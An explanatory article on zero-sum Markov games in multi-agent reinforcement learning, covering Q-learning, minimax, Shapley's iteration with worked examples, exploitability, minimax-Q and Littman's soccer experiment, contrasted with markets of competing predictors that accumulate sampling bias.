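# Zero-sum Markov games in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how they differ from markets where users select among predictors

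## Learning agents, games and competing predictors

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When the programs' aims directly conflict, researchers usually treat them as players in a zero-sum Markov game, a game of many steps in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A smaller literature covers a different kind of rivalry, between prediction services that compete for users and learn from the ones they attract.

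The video game Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth across a screen, is a simple zero-sum Markov game. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) used a separate neural network to control each paddle. Both networks take in the same screen image, and each picks one of four commands: move up, move down, stand still, or fire, which launches the ball. When a player misses the ball, it receives a reward of −1 and its opponent receives +1. Both networks keep learning from the rewards they receive.

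*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2020) begins with restaurant recommendations, an example of a market where users select among predictors. Yelp and Tripadvisor both use machine learning to predict what a user will like. Someone looking for dinner chooses the service she expects to advise her better, eats, and reviews the restaurant on that service. The service adds her review to its data and uses it to improve its model. The other service gets no review, so it has no data on whether she would have liked its suggestion.

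Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022) write in *Competition over data* that every agent in the game receives information from the shared environment and uses it to update. In the market, only the predictor that the user selects gets the label (the true answer for that user) and updates.

### One agent in a world that stays put

Reinforcement learning theory starts with a single agent, and it describes the world around that agent as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by five ingredients. There is a set of states and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′ once the agent has taken action a in state s, and a reward function attaches a number to that step. The last ingredient is the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further off. The agent's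 task is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a point in Pong scored ten steps from now counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of a point scored now. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. He notes that discounting has the useful side effect of encouraging players to win sooner.

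"Markov" means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of earlier history. A single frame of Pong fails this test because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the state has to include the ball's velocity or a few consecutive frames. For Pong to be an MDP for the left player, whatever controls the right paddle must also follow a fixed rule, as a simple built-in computer player might.

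A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Littman points out that in an MDP, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in the same state, so the agent never needs to choose actions at random.

Finding that policy is harder when the agent does not know the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, gets round this with a running score for every pair of state and action. The score is an estimate of the pair's Q-value, Q*(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An agent with correct Q-values need only pick the action with the highest one. To get there it starts from arbitrary numbers, and after each step, having received reward r and landed in state s′, it revises one entry:

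Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, a) + η·[ r + γ·max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The learning rate η is the weight on the new evidence, and max_b takes the highest entry among the actions b in the new state. Suppose the entry for "move up" is 0.20, the move earns no immediate reward, and the best action in the next state has an entry of 0.50. With γ = 0.9, that next entry is discounted to 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. With η = 0.1, the new entry for "move up" is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.225. Over many repetitions, the updates pass credit for a point back to the moves that set it up.

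Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true Q-values with probability 1 under certain conditions. Rewards must be bounded, the agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and the estimates must be stored in a table with one entry per state-action pair. For each pair, the learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Pong has far too many possible screens for a table, so Tampuu and colleagues estimated Q-values from the image with neural networks called Deep Q-Networks, which the theorem does not cover.

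In their proof, Watkins and Dayan treat each past step as a card in a growing deck. Replaying cards from the deck gives a simulation of the world, and the current Q-learning entries are exactly the optimal values for that simulation. As the deck grows, the simulation approaches the real world, but only because all the cards come from the same world.

### When the best policy has to be random

Rock-paper-scissors shows what goes wrong when an opponent can respond. It is a matrix game, in which both players choose once, at the same time, and a table gives the agent's reward for each pair of choices. The opponent's reward is the same number with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum.

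| Agent plays | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

An agent that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, and the other two fixed choices fare no better. So let the agent use a mixed strategy, playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities p_R, p_P and p_S. Its expected reward is then:

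- p_P − p_S against rock
- p_S − p_R against paper
- p_R − p_P against scissors

The three lines sum to zero whatever the probabilities, so the lowest of them cannot be above zero. It equals zero only when all three do, which requires playing each move one third of the time. Littman gets the same answer from linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest guaranteed score that a set of such constraints allows. Even a moderate preference for one move lowers the guaranteed score. An agent that plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

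This way of choosing is minimax. It scores each policy by its result against the opponent that is worst for it, and then picks the policy with the best score. Writing π(a) for the probability of action a, o for the opponent's action and R(a, o) for the agent's reward, the value of the game is

V = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a)·R(a, o)

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can calculate the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself, and its opponent can calculate the lowest expected payoff it can hold the agent to. In rock-paper-scissors, if each had to commit to one action that the other could foresee, the agent could guarantee itself only −1, while the opponent could hold it to no less than +1. With mixed strategies, in which players choose their actions at random with set probabilities, both values are 0. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies make the two values equal in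 every finite two-player zero-sum game.

In a zero-sum Markov game, the best policy may need to be random because the players move at the same time. Littman explains that the agent doesn't know the opponent's current move and has to keep the opponent from predicting its own. In games with alternating turns, such as backgammon or tic-tac-toe, some deterministic policy does as well as the best random one. Both paddles in Pong move at once, so in principle the best policy there may need to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

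Minimax is a cautious standard that can forgo winnings against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one-third earns zero on average against an expert. It also earns zero on average against a child who always plays rock, even though always playing paper would beat that child every time. A player who knows the opponent is weak may reasonably want a different policy.

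A Nash equilibrium extends the idea to games that need not be zero-sum. It is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. If both players in rock-paper-scissors use the one-third policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of minimax policies, and they all give the same value.

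In games that are not zero-sum, knowing the equilibria may not tell players what to do. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane are in equilibrium if both keep left and also if both keep right, so knowing this does not help either of them choose. Zhang and colleagues report a more basic objection, that equilibrium is a reasonable target for players who are perfectly rational and can reason without limit about each other's reasoning, but real learning agents are not like that. One alternative they describe is to look for the best way of learning against a fixed class of opponents.

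### Several learners at once

Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves two or more agents learning in the same environment. Zhang and colleagues classify its problems by how the agents' rewards relate. In cooperative problems, the agents usually share one reward. In competitive problems, their rewards sum to zero, and in mixed problems, their rewards can be related in any way.

Tampuu and colleagues produced competitive, cooperative and mixed versions of Pong by changing one number. They kept the penalty for missing the ball at −1 and varied the reward for scoring, ρ. At ρ = +1, Pong is the usual zero-sum game. At ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so they share an interest in keeping it in play. At ρ = 0, scoring earns nothing but missing still loses a point, so the players' interests are partly opposed.

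In all these cases, each agent's environment includes at least one other learner, which creates a problem called non-stationarity. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change even when the game and its own policy stay the same, because the other agents have updated their policies. For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent that plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, averages +1/4 per round against an opponent who always plays rock. If the opponent learns to always play scissors instead, the agent's average falls to −1/4, even though its own policy hasn't changed.

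The older cards in the deck describe how the opponent used to behave. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a fixed environment, but here the environment changes, partly in response to the learner. If the opponent's behavior eventually stops changing, the old cards lose their influence and the agent can adapt. If both agents keep learning, their behavior may never stay fixed long enough for either to do so.

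Learning agents may instead cycle through strategies without settling on one. The best reply to rock is paper, the best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock again. *DeepMind Lab2D* (2020) presents a platform for two-dimensional learning environments, including a game built on this cycle called Running With Scissors. Players walk around a map gathering rocks, papers and scissors before they confront each other, so an agent has to learn how to play rock as well as when. Changing strategy can mean learning a new route. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that earlier research on the plain repeated game often found cyclic play, and that some studies discuss the possibility of chaos.

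One response is for each agent to keep track of what every agent does, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. Two Pong players with four commands each have 16 joint actions, while ten such players would have 4¹⁰, just over a million. Independent learning avoids this growth by having each agent treat the others as part of its environment and learn from its own observations and rewards. Tampuu and colleagues chose it for Pong because it is simple and fast, and because it gave consistent results on their tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that independent learners may fail to converge in theory, though they sometimes do well enough in practice. It is therefore reasonable to try independent learning first, but not to assume that the resulting policy is hard to beat.

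### Predictors that learn from labels

Non-stationarity has a large literature. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) covers algorithms from bandit problems to game theory but leaves out changing environments with no other active agents, such as news recommenders and online supervised learning. The restaurant services resemble the excluded cases because they do supervised learning, and the covered cases because their rivals also learn.

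In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that each pair some features, the facts known in advance, with a label, the answer to predict. Kwon and colleagues give a case from car insurance, in which the features are a driver's demographic details, driving record and claims history, and the label is the plan she would prefer within her budget. A predictor is a model that guesses the label from the features. The set of examples it learns from is its training sample.

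A label carries more information than a reward. A Pong player who loses a point learns that things went badly, but not which move would have saved the ball. A diner's review can come much closer to giving a restaurant recommendation service the right answer. The difficulty is that the service sees reviews only from the diners who use it.

The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that training examples are drawn independently from the population for which the model will make predictions. Sampling bias violates this assumption. Suppose 40% of a city's diners are students and 60% are families, but 80% of the reviewers on a restaurant recommendation service are students. The service's model will probably learn students' tastes better. If it predicts correctly for 90% of students and 50% of families, it is right 82% of the time among its reviewers (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%). Across the city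 it is right only 66% of the time, but the company would not see this difference if it looked only at its own reviews.

In the market that Ginart and colleagues describe, every predictor begins with seed data, a small unbiased sample. Bias enters later through users' choices, which depend on how well each predictor already serves them. The sample that reaches each predictor can therefore drift even if users' tastes stay the same.

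In the restaurant example, the harm is a mediocre dinner. *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), applies the same reasoning to banks. A bank whose data come mostly from white, middle-aged customers becomes good at predicting which of them will repay a loan, but misses creditworthy applicants from other groups. Those applicants take their business elsewhere, so the bank doesn't get their repayment records.

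## Writing a competition as a zero-sum Markov game and solving it

A Markov game has many steps, like an MDP, but instead of a single decision-maker it has players who choose simultaneously at each step, as in the rock-paper-scissors table. Shapley (1953) introduced this model in *Stochastic Games* and showed how to solve it for two players whose rewards sum to zero. Solan and Vieille (2015) describe it in *Stochastic games* as the first general dynamic model of a game.

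### Writing the game down

To set up a two-player zero-sum Markov game, a modeller lists:

- the states s that play can be in
- the actions a of one player, the row player, and the actions o of the other, the column player
- the probability P(s′ | s, a, o) of each next state s′
- the reward R(s, a, o) that the row player wins from the column player
- a discount factor γ

Both players see the state and then choose actions at the same time. The column player receives −R, so one reward function covers both. The row player tries to maximize the discounted total of R, and the column player tries to minimize it.

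Littman wrote a small version of soccer as a zero-sum Markov game. Two players stand on different squares of a 4 × 5 grid, and one of them has the ball. There are 20 × 19 placements and two possible ball-holders, which gives 760 states. Each player can move in four directions or stand still, so every state has 25 joint actions. The game carries out the two moves in random order, which makes the transitions probabilistic. A goal is worth one point, and γ is 0.9.

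A zero-sum Markov game requires the players' rewards to sum to zero at every step, which is worth checking before solving it. If the rewards always sum to some other constant, subtracting half of that constant from each player's reward makes the game zero-sum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) therefore treats two-player constant-sum games as zero-sum games on a different scale. But giving the winner 1 and the loser 0 at the end of a match does not produce a constant sum, because the rewards sum to 0 during play and to 1 at the end. With discounting, the players' combined total is then larger in a short match than in a long one. Scoring the result as +1 and −1 avoids this. Costs that both sides bear, such as fuel or legal fees, also make the game non-zero-sum, since both sides gain by ending the contest early.

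The state also has to include everything from the past that affects what can happen next. If two different histories lead to the same recorded state, the same pair of actions should have the same consequences after both. For example, if Littman's soccer had a rule against holding the ball for more than five turns, the positions alone would not be enough, and the state would need a turn counter. The opponent's habits do not belong in the state, because they are part of the opponent's policy, not the rules.

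### The value of a state

Shapley's result is that the value of each state equals the value of a matrix game. Each entry in the table for state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever play goes next:

Q(s, a, o) = R(s, a, o) + γ·Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, o)·V(s′)

The value of the state is then the usual minimax value of that table:

V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a)·Q(s, a, o)

Since the values appear on both sides, we compute them iteratively, starting with a guess for each state, such as zero. We build the tables from these guesses, solve each table to get new values, and repeat with the new values. If every initial guess is zero, the values after k rounds are those of the same game stopped after k steps.

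*Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) points out that Richard Bellman's value iteration for MDPs works in the same way. Each round of value iteration takes the best action in each state, while the two-player version solves a matrix game there, usually by linear programming. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the minimax-Q algorithm can estimate the values from play.

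### A game to solve by hand

Suppose two players each pick 1 or 2. If they pick the same number, the row player wins that amount and play ends. If the picks differ, nobody wins anything and they play again, with γ = 0.5.

The game has one state in which the players still have a choice to make. Call its value v. A replay is worth c = 0.5v today, so the table is:

| | Column picks 1 | Column picks 2 |
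|---|---|---|
| Row picks 1 | 1 | c |
| Row picks 2 | c | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the row player picks 1. The row player expects p + (1 − p)c against a pick of 1, and pc + 2(1 − p) against a pick of 2. As long as c is below 1, the first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. That happens at

p = (2 − c) / (3 − 2c)

and putting this p back into either expression gives

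v = (2 − c²) / (3 − 2c)

| Round | Old v | c | New v | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.810 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.810 | 0.405 | 0.838 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 0.838 | 0.419 | 0.844 | 0.731 |
| Limit | 0.845 | 0.423 | 0.845 | 0.732 |

The game is worth 0.845 to the row player, who should pick 1 with probability 0.732. The row player favours the smaller prize because picking 2 more often would let the column player always pick 1 and seldom lose anything. The table is symmetric, so the column player's best policy is also to pick 1 with probability 0.732.

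### Why the iteration converges

The proof uses the fact that if the tables of two matrix games have the same shape and differ by at most d in every entry, the values of the games differ by at most d. A policy that guarantees some amount in one table guarantees at least that amount minus d in the other, because no entry is more than d lower. The same reasoning applies with the tables swapped.

Now take two different guesses, V and W, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. The two guesses lead to tables with the same immediate rewards, so the entries differ only in their discounted future values. Each future value is an average over next states, and an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. The entries therefore differ by at most γD, and so do the values of the tables. Writing TV for the new values that one round produces from V:

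max_s |TV(s) − TW(s)| ≤ γ·max_s |V(s) − W(s)|

A map that shrinks every gap by a fixed factor is called a contraction. The equation has at most one solution, because a round would leave two solutions unchanged and yet bring them closer together, which is impossible. Each change is also at most γ times the previous one, so the iterates converge to a limit, V*, from any starting point.

We still need to show that V*, the solution of the equation, is the value of the full game. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, restates Shapley's original argument, which uses a chance that the game ends at each step instead of a discount. If no reward is larger than M, everything after step k is worth at most γᵏ·M/(1 − γ), which approaches zero as k grows. The values of the games stopped after k steps therefore approach the value of the endless game. In the example, M is 2, and everything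 after the tenth step is worth at most 0.004.

The error in the example is guaranteed to at least halve with each iteration. It actually falls to about a fifth each time, from 0.845 to 0.179, 0.036 and 0.007, because future value only matters when the picks differ. Under the best policies, that happens in 39% of rounds, and 0.5 × 0.39 is about 0.2.

Convergence is much slower when future rewards count for more. An error is guaranteed to shrink to a thousandth of its size within 10 rounds at γ = 0.5, but only within 688 rounds at γ = 0.99.

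The argument fails without discounting. If γ = 1 in the example, c equals v, and every number from 1 to 2 solves the equation. If v = 1.5, for instance, the row player can secure 1.5 in the table by picking 2, and the column player's best reply is 1. Because the picks differ, they replay and make the same picks each time, so the row player never receives the 1.5. Littman notes that some undiscounted games have no optimal policy because it is always better to put off a risky action a little longer.

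### Why the players do not need a memory

A policy can depend on the whole history of a match, but in a discounted two-player zero-sum game, each player has a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, that guarantees at least as high an expected return as any history-dependent policy can.

Suppose that in every state s the row player uses the best mix for the table built from V*. Then, whatever the column player does, the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state is at least V*(s). Applying this inequality at each of the first k steps shows that the expected discounted reward over those steps, plus γᵏ times the expected V* of the state reached, is at least V* of the starting state. The γᵏ term goes to zero as k grows, so the row player's expected total discounted reward is at least V* of the starting state.

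This argument holds however much the column player remembers, so even an opponent who uses the full history of play cannot hold the row player below V* on average. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the column player a stationary policy that concedes at most V* on average.

### Exploitability

Most policies are not optimal, and a modeller will want to know how bad a given one is. Exploitability is how far a fixed policy falls below the value of the game when it meets the opponent that is best against it:

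exploitability(π) = V* − (the expected total for π against its worst opponent)

Finding that opponent is a single-agent problem because, once the row player's policy is fixed, the column player faces an ordinary MDP, as Garrido-Merchán explains. At least one best reply is therefore deterministic, so in the two-pick game it is enough to test an opponent who always picks 1 and one who always picks 2.

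If the row player plays each action with probability 0.5 against an opponent who always picks 1, half the rounds end with a win of 1 and the other half lead to a replay. The expected total x satisfies x = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5x, so x = 0.667. Against an opponent who always picks 2, the same calculation gives 1.333. The row player's strategy therefore guarantees only 0.667, and its exploitability is 0.845 − 0.667, which is 0.179 when calculated from the unrounded values.

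| Row's chance of picking 1 | Against always 1 | Against always 2 | Guaranteed | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.179 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.045 |
| 0.732 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0 |

A player who ignored replays would choose a chance of 0.667. The player loses little by doing so here, because most rounds end the game.

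A policy can do well against one opponent and still be exploitable. If both players choose each action half the time, the row player earns 1.0 on average, more than the game's value, because the column player isn't exploiting the row player's exploitable policy. Garrido-Merchán gives a larger example with two states, γ = 0.9 and a value of 4.737 to the row player from the starting state. With one pair of fixed policies, the row player earns 6.711 from that state, again because the column player responds poorly. He concludes that a return curve from self-play describes the pair of policies, not either policy alone.

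A related measure, NashConv, adds up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. When both players mix half and half, each could gain 0.333 by switching, the row player to always picking 2 and the column player to always picking 1, so NashConv is 0.667. NashConv is useful when the value of the game is unknown, because the calculation does not need it. In games as large as StarCraft II, even a best response is too hard to compute exactly, so researchers have to train opponents that approximate it.

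### When players take turns

Because players who alternate don't need to randomize, Littman can replace linear programming with a simpler rule, shown here for a row player who moves first:

V(s) = max_a min_o Q(s, a, o)

For each of its actions, the row player finds the column player's most damaging reply, then picks the action with the best worst-case payoff. If the column player moves first, the order of max and min reverses.

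The value of the two-pick game depends on the order of play. If the row player picks first, the column player can always pick the other number, so the row player never wins anything and the game is worth 0. If the column player picks first, the row player can always match, so the column player picks 1 to limit the loss and the game is worth 1. If they pick simultaneously, the game is worth 0.845. Before using the simpler rule, a modeller should therefore check whether the second player sees the first move.

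This can matter even when the opponent is only an uncertain environment. Garrido-Merchán describes an agent choosing between two actions, where a good outcome is worth 10. Action a succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and action b with probability 0.7. If the environment can respond to the choice in the worst possible way, a is worth 6 and b is worth 7, so the agent should choose b. If the environment has to commit before the agent acts, the best policy may be random.

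Turn-taking also makes exact answers simpler. Once the players' deterministic policies are fixed, the values solve a set of linear equations, so they are rational if all the inputs are. The simultaneous two-pick game has only rational numbers in its rules, but its value is 2 − 2/√3, which is irrational. This rarely matters in practice, because value iteration approximates the values closely enough when the discount is not too near 1.

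Theorists have recently made progress on algorithms that solve alternating-turn games exactly and do not slow down as the discount approaches 1. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives an algorithm for games in which players care about their average reward per step. It runs in polynomial time if the number of positions where chance decides the next move is fixed. The exponent can double with each extra chance position, so the algorithm suits games with very few of them. The paper also describes a 2026 OpenAI algorithm that handles any number of chance positions and determines where the value is at least zero. That algorithm's running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

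### When players cannot see everything

Shapley's method assumes that both players see the state, but in poker each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem this causes using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. The best policy plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

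Now suppose that player 1 moves first but player 2 does not see the move. When both play well, each of player 1's three moves is worth 0, so a program that looks one move ahead and compares these values cannot tell that the 40-40-20 mix is better than always playing rock. But the value of a move depends on how often player 1 makes it, and rock would be worth less than 0 if player 1 always played it.

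Solving a whole table at once avoids this problem when only the current move is hidden. Private cards are harder because they stay hidden over many moves. To predict an opponent, a player needs beliefs about what the opponent has seen, and the opponent's behavior depends on its own beliefs about what the player has seen. Garrido-Merchán notes that no finite summary of these beliefs is enough in general.

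One solution is to write out an extensive-form game, a tree of every possible sequence of moves, with the positions a player cannot tell apart grouped together. Zhang and colleagues report that algorithms can solve such games in polynomial time under mild conditions, including that players remember what they have seen and done. But the time is polynomial in the size of the tree, which can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

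Brown and colleagues instead change what counts as a state. They imagine a card game in which only a referee sees the players' cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card, and the referee picks a move using the probabilities for the real card. This game is strategically the same as the original, but the players all know the same things. The new state, called a public belief state, lists the probability that each player holds each card.

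In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, so methods that rely on state values work again. But the states and actions are large. When each player holds one card from a 52-card deck, a state contains 104 probabilities and a single action contains 156. Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, uses neural networks to estimate the values, and it beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

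### More than two players, or rewards that do not cancel

Most of this theory is specific to two-player zero-sum games. General-sum games, where the rewards can add up to anything, still have a stationary equilibrium. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, credit Fink with extending Shapley's existence result to these games with any number of players. But combining policies from different equilibria no longer always gives another equilibrium. If one driver on a narrow lane follows the keep-left equilibrium and the other follows the keep-right one, they crash.

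The iteration also breaks down in games that aren't zero-sum, where the natural replacement for the minimax value of each table is the players' payoffs at a Nash equilibrium. A table can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and even when it has only one, a small change in the table can make the payoffs jump. Suppose only the column player has a choice. Left gives the column player x and the row player 10, and right gives both of them 0. If x rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the column player switches from right to left, and the row player's payoff jumps from 0 to 10. The contraction proof relied on the fact that, in a zero-sum game, changing each entry of the table by at most 0.02 changes the value by at most 0.02.

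Garrido-Merchán describes a 2005 proof by Zinkevich and colleagues that two general-sum games can have identical Q-values at equilibrium but different equilibrium policies. No rule that uses only the Q-values can give the right policy in both games, however accurate the values are.

Deng and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium in a general-sum Markov game is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but computer scientists doubt that any fast method can solve all of them.

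In matrix games, one way around this difficulty is to let the players coordinate through a shared random signal. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by ignoring the signal and committing to an action in advance. Linear programming finds these equilibria quickly in matrix games. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that finding stationary coarse correlated equilibria in Markov games is PPAD-hard, even with two players who alternate turns and a discount factor of one half. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the problem is still hard when only one player affects the transitions. Garrido-Merchán reports that algorithms can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if policies can change over time.

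A zero-sum game with three players can be as hard to solve as a two-player general-sum game. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who does nothing and receives minus the sum of the other two rewards. The bystander doesn't affect the original players' choices or rewards, so their problem is exactly as hard as before.

Matrix games are an exception if each player's reward is the sum of its rewards from separate contests with individual opponents and all the players' rewards sum to zero. Equilibria in these games are easy to compute. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, extended this structure to Markov games, where it also restricts how the players can jointly affect the next state. They found that computing stationary equilibria is still PPAD-hard unless the contests form a star, with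 one central player facing all the others. For other networks, they give algorithms that find equilibria whose policies change over time.

A player in any of these games can compute a safe policy by treating all the others as one opponent who wants to minimize that player's reward. The result is a two-player zero-sum Markov game, so Shapley's method applies, and the guarantee holds whatever the others want. But the policy can be much too cautious. A driver on the narrow lane who assumes that the oncoming driver wants a crash can do no better than pick a side at random, and will crash half the time even if the other driver always keeps left.

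## Learning a zero-sum Markov game from play

Shapley's iteration uses the rewards and transition probabilities of every state. A player who does not know them has to learn from matches, and how well it can learn depends on what it observes. Almost every method assumes that the player sees the current state and its own reward. Some methods also require the opponent's actions, and a few require the opponent's policy, which is the probabilities with which the opponent chooses those actions. For example, a goalkeeper sees where a penalty went, but not how often the kicker would have shot the other way.

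| What the player observes | What it can estimate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| State and own reward | How well each of its own actions does against the opponent's current behavior | Independent Q-learning, decentralized Q-learning, V-learning |
| Also the opponent's action | The whole table of joint actions in each state | Minimax-Q |
| Also the opponent's policy, or the average reward of every own action against it | Which actions to favor, without having to try them | Gradient methods |

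In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) give examples where players do see each other's actions. Companies see their competitors' prices, and a security team may see which targets an attacker probed. In self-play, a designer who runs both players can record everything.

### Minimax-Q, line by line

Littman adapted Q-learning to zero-sum Markov games by adding the opponent's action to the table. His algorithm, minimax-Q, stores a score Q(s, a, o) for each state and pair of actions, a value V(s) for each state, and a policy π. It runs as follows:

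1. Set every Q and V to 1, give all actions equal probability, and set the learning rate η to 1.
2. In state s, pick a uniformly random action with a small fixed probability, to keep exploring. Otherwise draw an action from π.
3. After playing a against o, receiving reward r and landing in s′, revise one entry: Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, a, o) + η·[ r + γ·V(s′) ].
4. Treat the entries for state s as a matrix game and solve it by linear programming. Store the best mix as the policy for s and the amount it guarantees as V(s).
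5. Multiply η by a number slightly below 1 and go back to step 2.

The algorithm never needs the transition probabilities, because the next states turn up in play with the right frequencies.

Take the two-pick game, in which matching picks win the row player that number and different picks lead to a replay with γ = 0.5. Suppose the row player's current table is:

| | Column picks 1 | Column picks 2 |
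|---|---|---|
| Row picks 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Row picks 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The best mix for this table picks 1 with probability 0.75 and guarantees 0.875. Suppose the row player then picks 1, the column player picks 2, and they replay. The reward is 0 and the discounted value of the replay is 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375. With η = 0.5, the top-right entry becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4375 = 0.469. Solving the table again gives a probability of 0.738 and a value of 0.869, which are closer to the correct answers, 0.732 and 0.845.

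Littman could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls that he and Csaba Szepesvári later found conditions that guarantee it. Shreyas and Vijesh (2024) give these conditions in *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*. Play must visit every combination of state and joint action infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy the same conditions as in Q-learning, which include having an infinite sum. Littman multiplied the rate by a constant below 1 at every step, which makes the sum finite. As a result, the learned value of a state and joint action that play rarely reaches can stop changing while it is still wrong.

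The first condition depends partly on the opponent, who has no reason to help. In his retrospective, Littman concedes that an uncooperative opponent might keep minimax-Q in a small part of the game, so that it plays very badly elsewhere. He prefers the guarantees of R-Max, a 2002 algorithm that builds an approximate model of the game and assumes the largest possible reward wherever it has too little data. This assumption draws the player toward unfamiliar states, and R-Max plays near-optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps.

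Minimax-Q also has to solve a linear program after every move. Littman suggests that approximate solutions might be enough, since the tables change slowly. In games with alternating turns, a simpler max-min rule replaces the linear program.

### Littman's soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on his soccer game, which uses a 4 × 5 grid and a discount factor of 0.9. A player who tries to enter the other's square does not move, and the player already there gets the ball. A good defender therefore stands where the attacker wants to go. After each goal, the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random.

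He trained four policies for one million steps each. Two used minimax-Q and two used ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's actions. For each algorithm, one learner trained against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same kind. All four explored on 20% of steps, and their learning rates fell from 1 to 0.01.

Littman then froze each policy and tested it over 100,000 steps against an opponent that moved at random, one that followed simple hand-written rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger trained by Q-learning to beat the frozen policy. Each step had a 10% chance of ending the game in a draw, to imitate discounting.

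| Policy | Wins against random | Wins against hand-written rules | Wins against its challenger | Completed games against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% | 4,300 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% | 4,400 |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% | 5,500 |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% | 1,200 |

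Playing the random opponent did not distinguish the policies. Results against the hand-written rules were misleading, because the policy that did best against them never scored against its challenger. Littman found that this policy had, by luck, learned a perfect defense against those rules.

Q-learning fails against a challenger because it learns a deterministic policy, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defense. Littman describes a position where a defender blocks the attacker, and the attacker has two useful moves, standing still or moving south. If the attacker always makes the same choice, a defender who has learned it can block forever, but an attacker who chooses at random will sometimes find an opening.

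An optimal policy would break even against any challenger, since the game is symmetric. The minimax-Q policies did worse, so one million steps was not enough for them to converge. They may be weaker than the results suggest, because a better-trained challenger might have beaten them more often.

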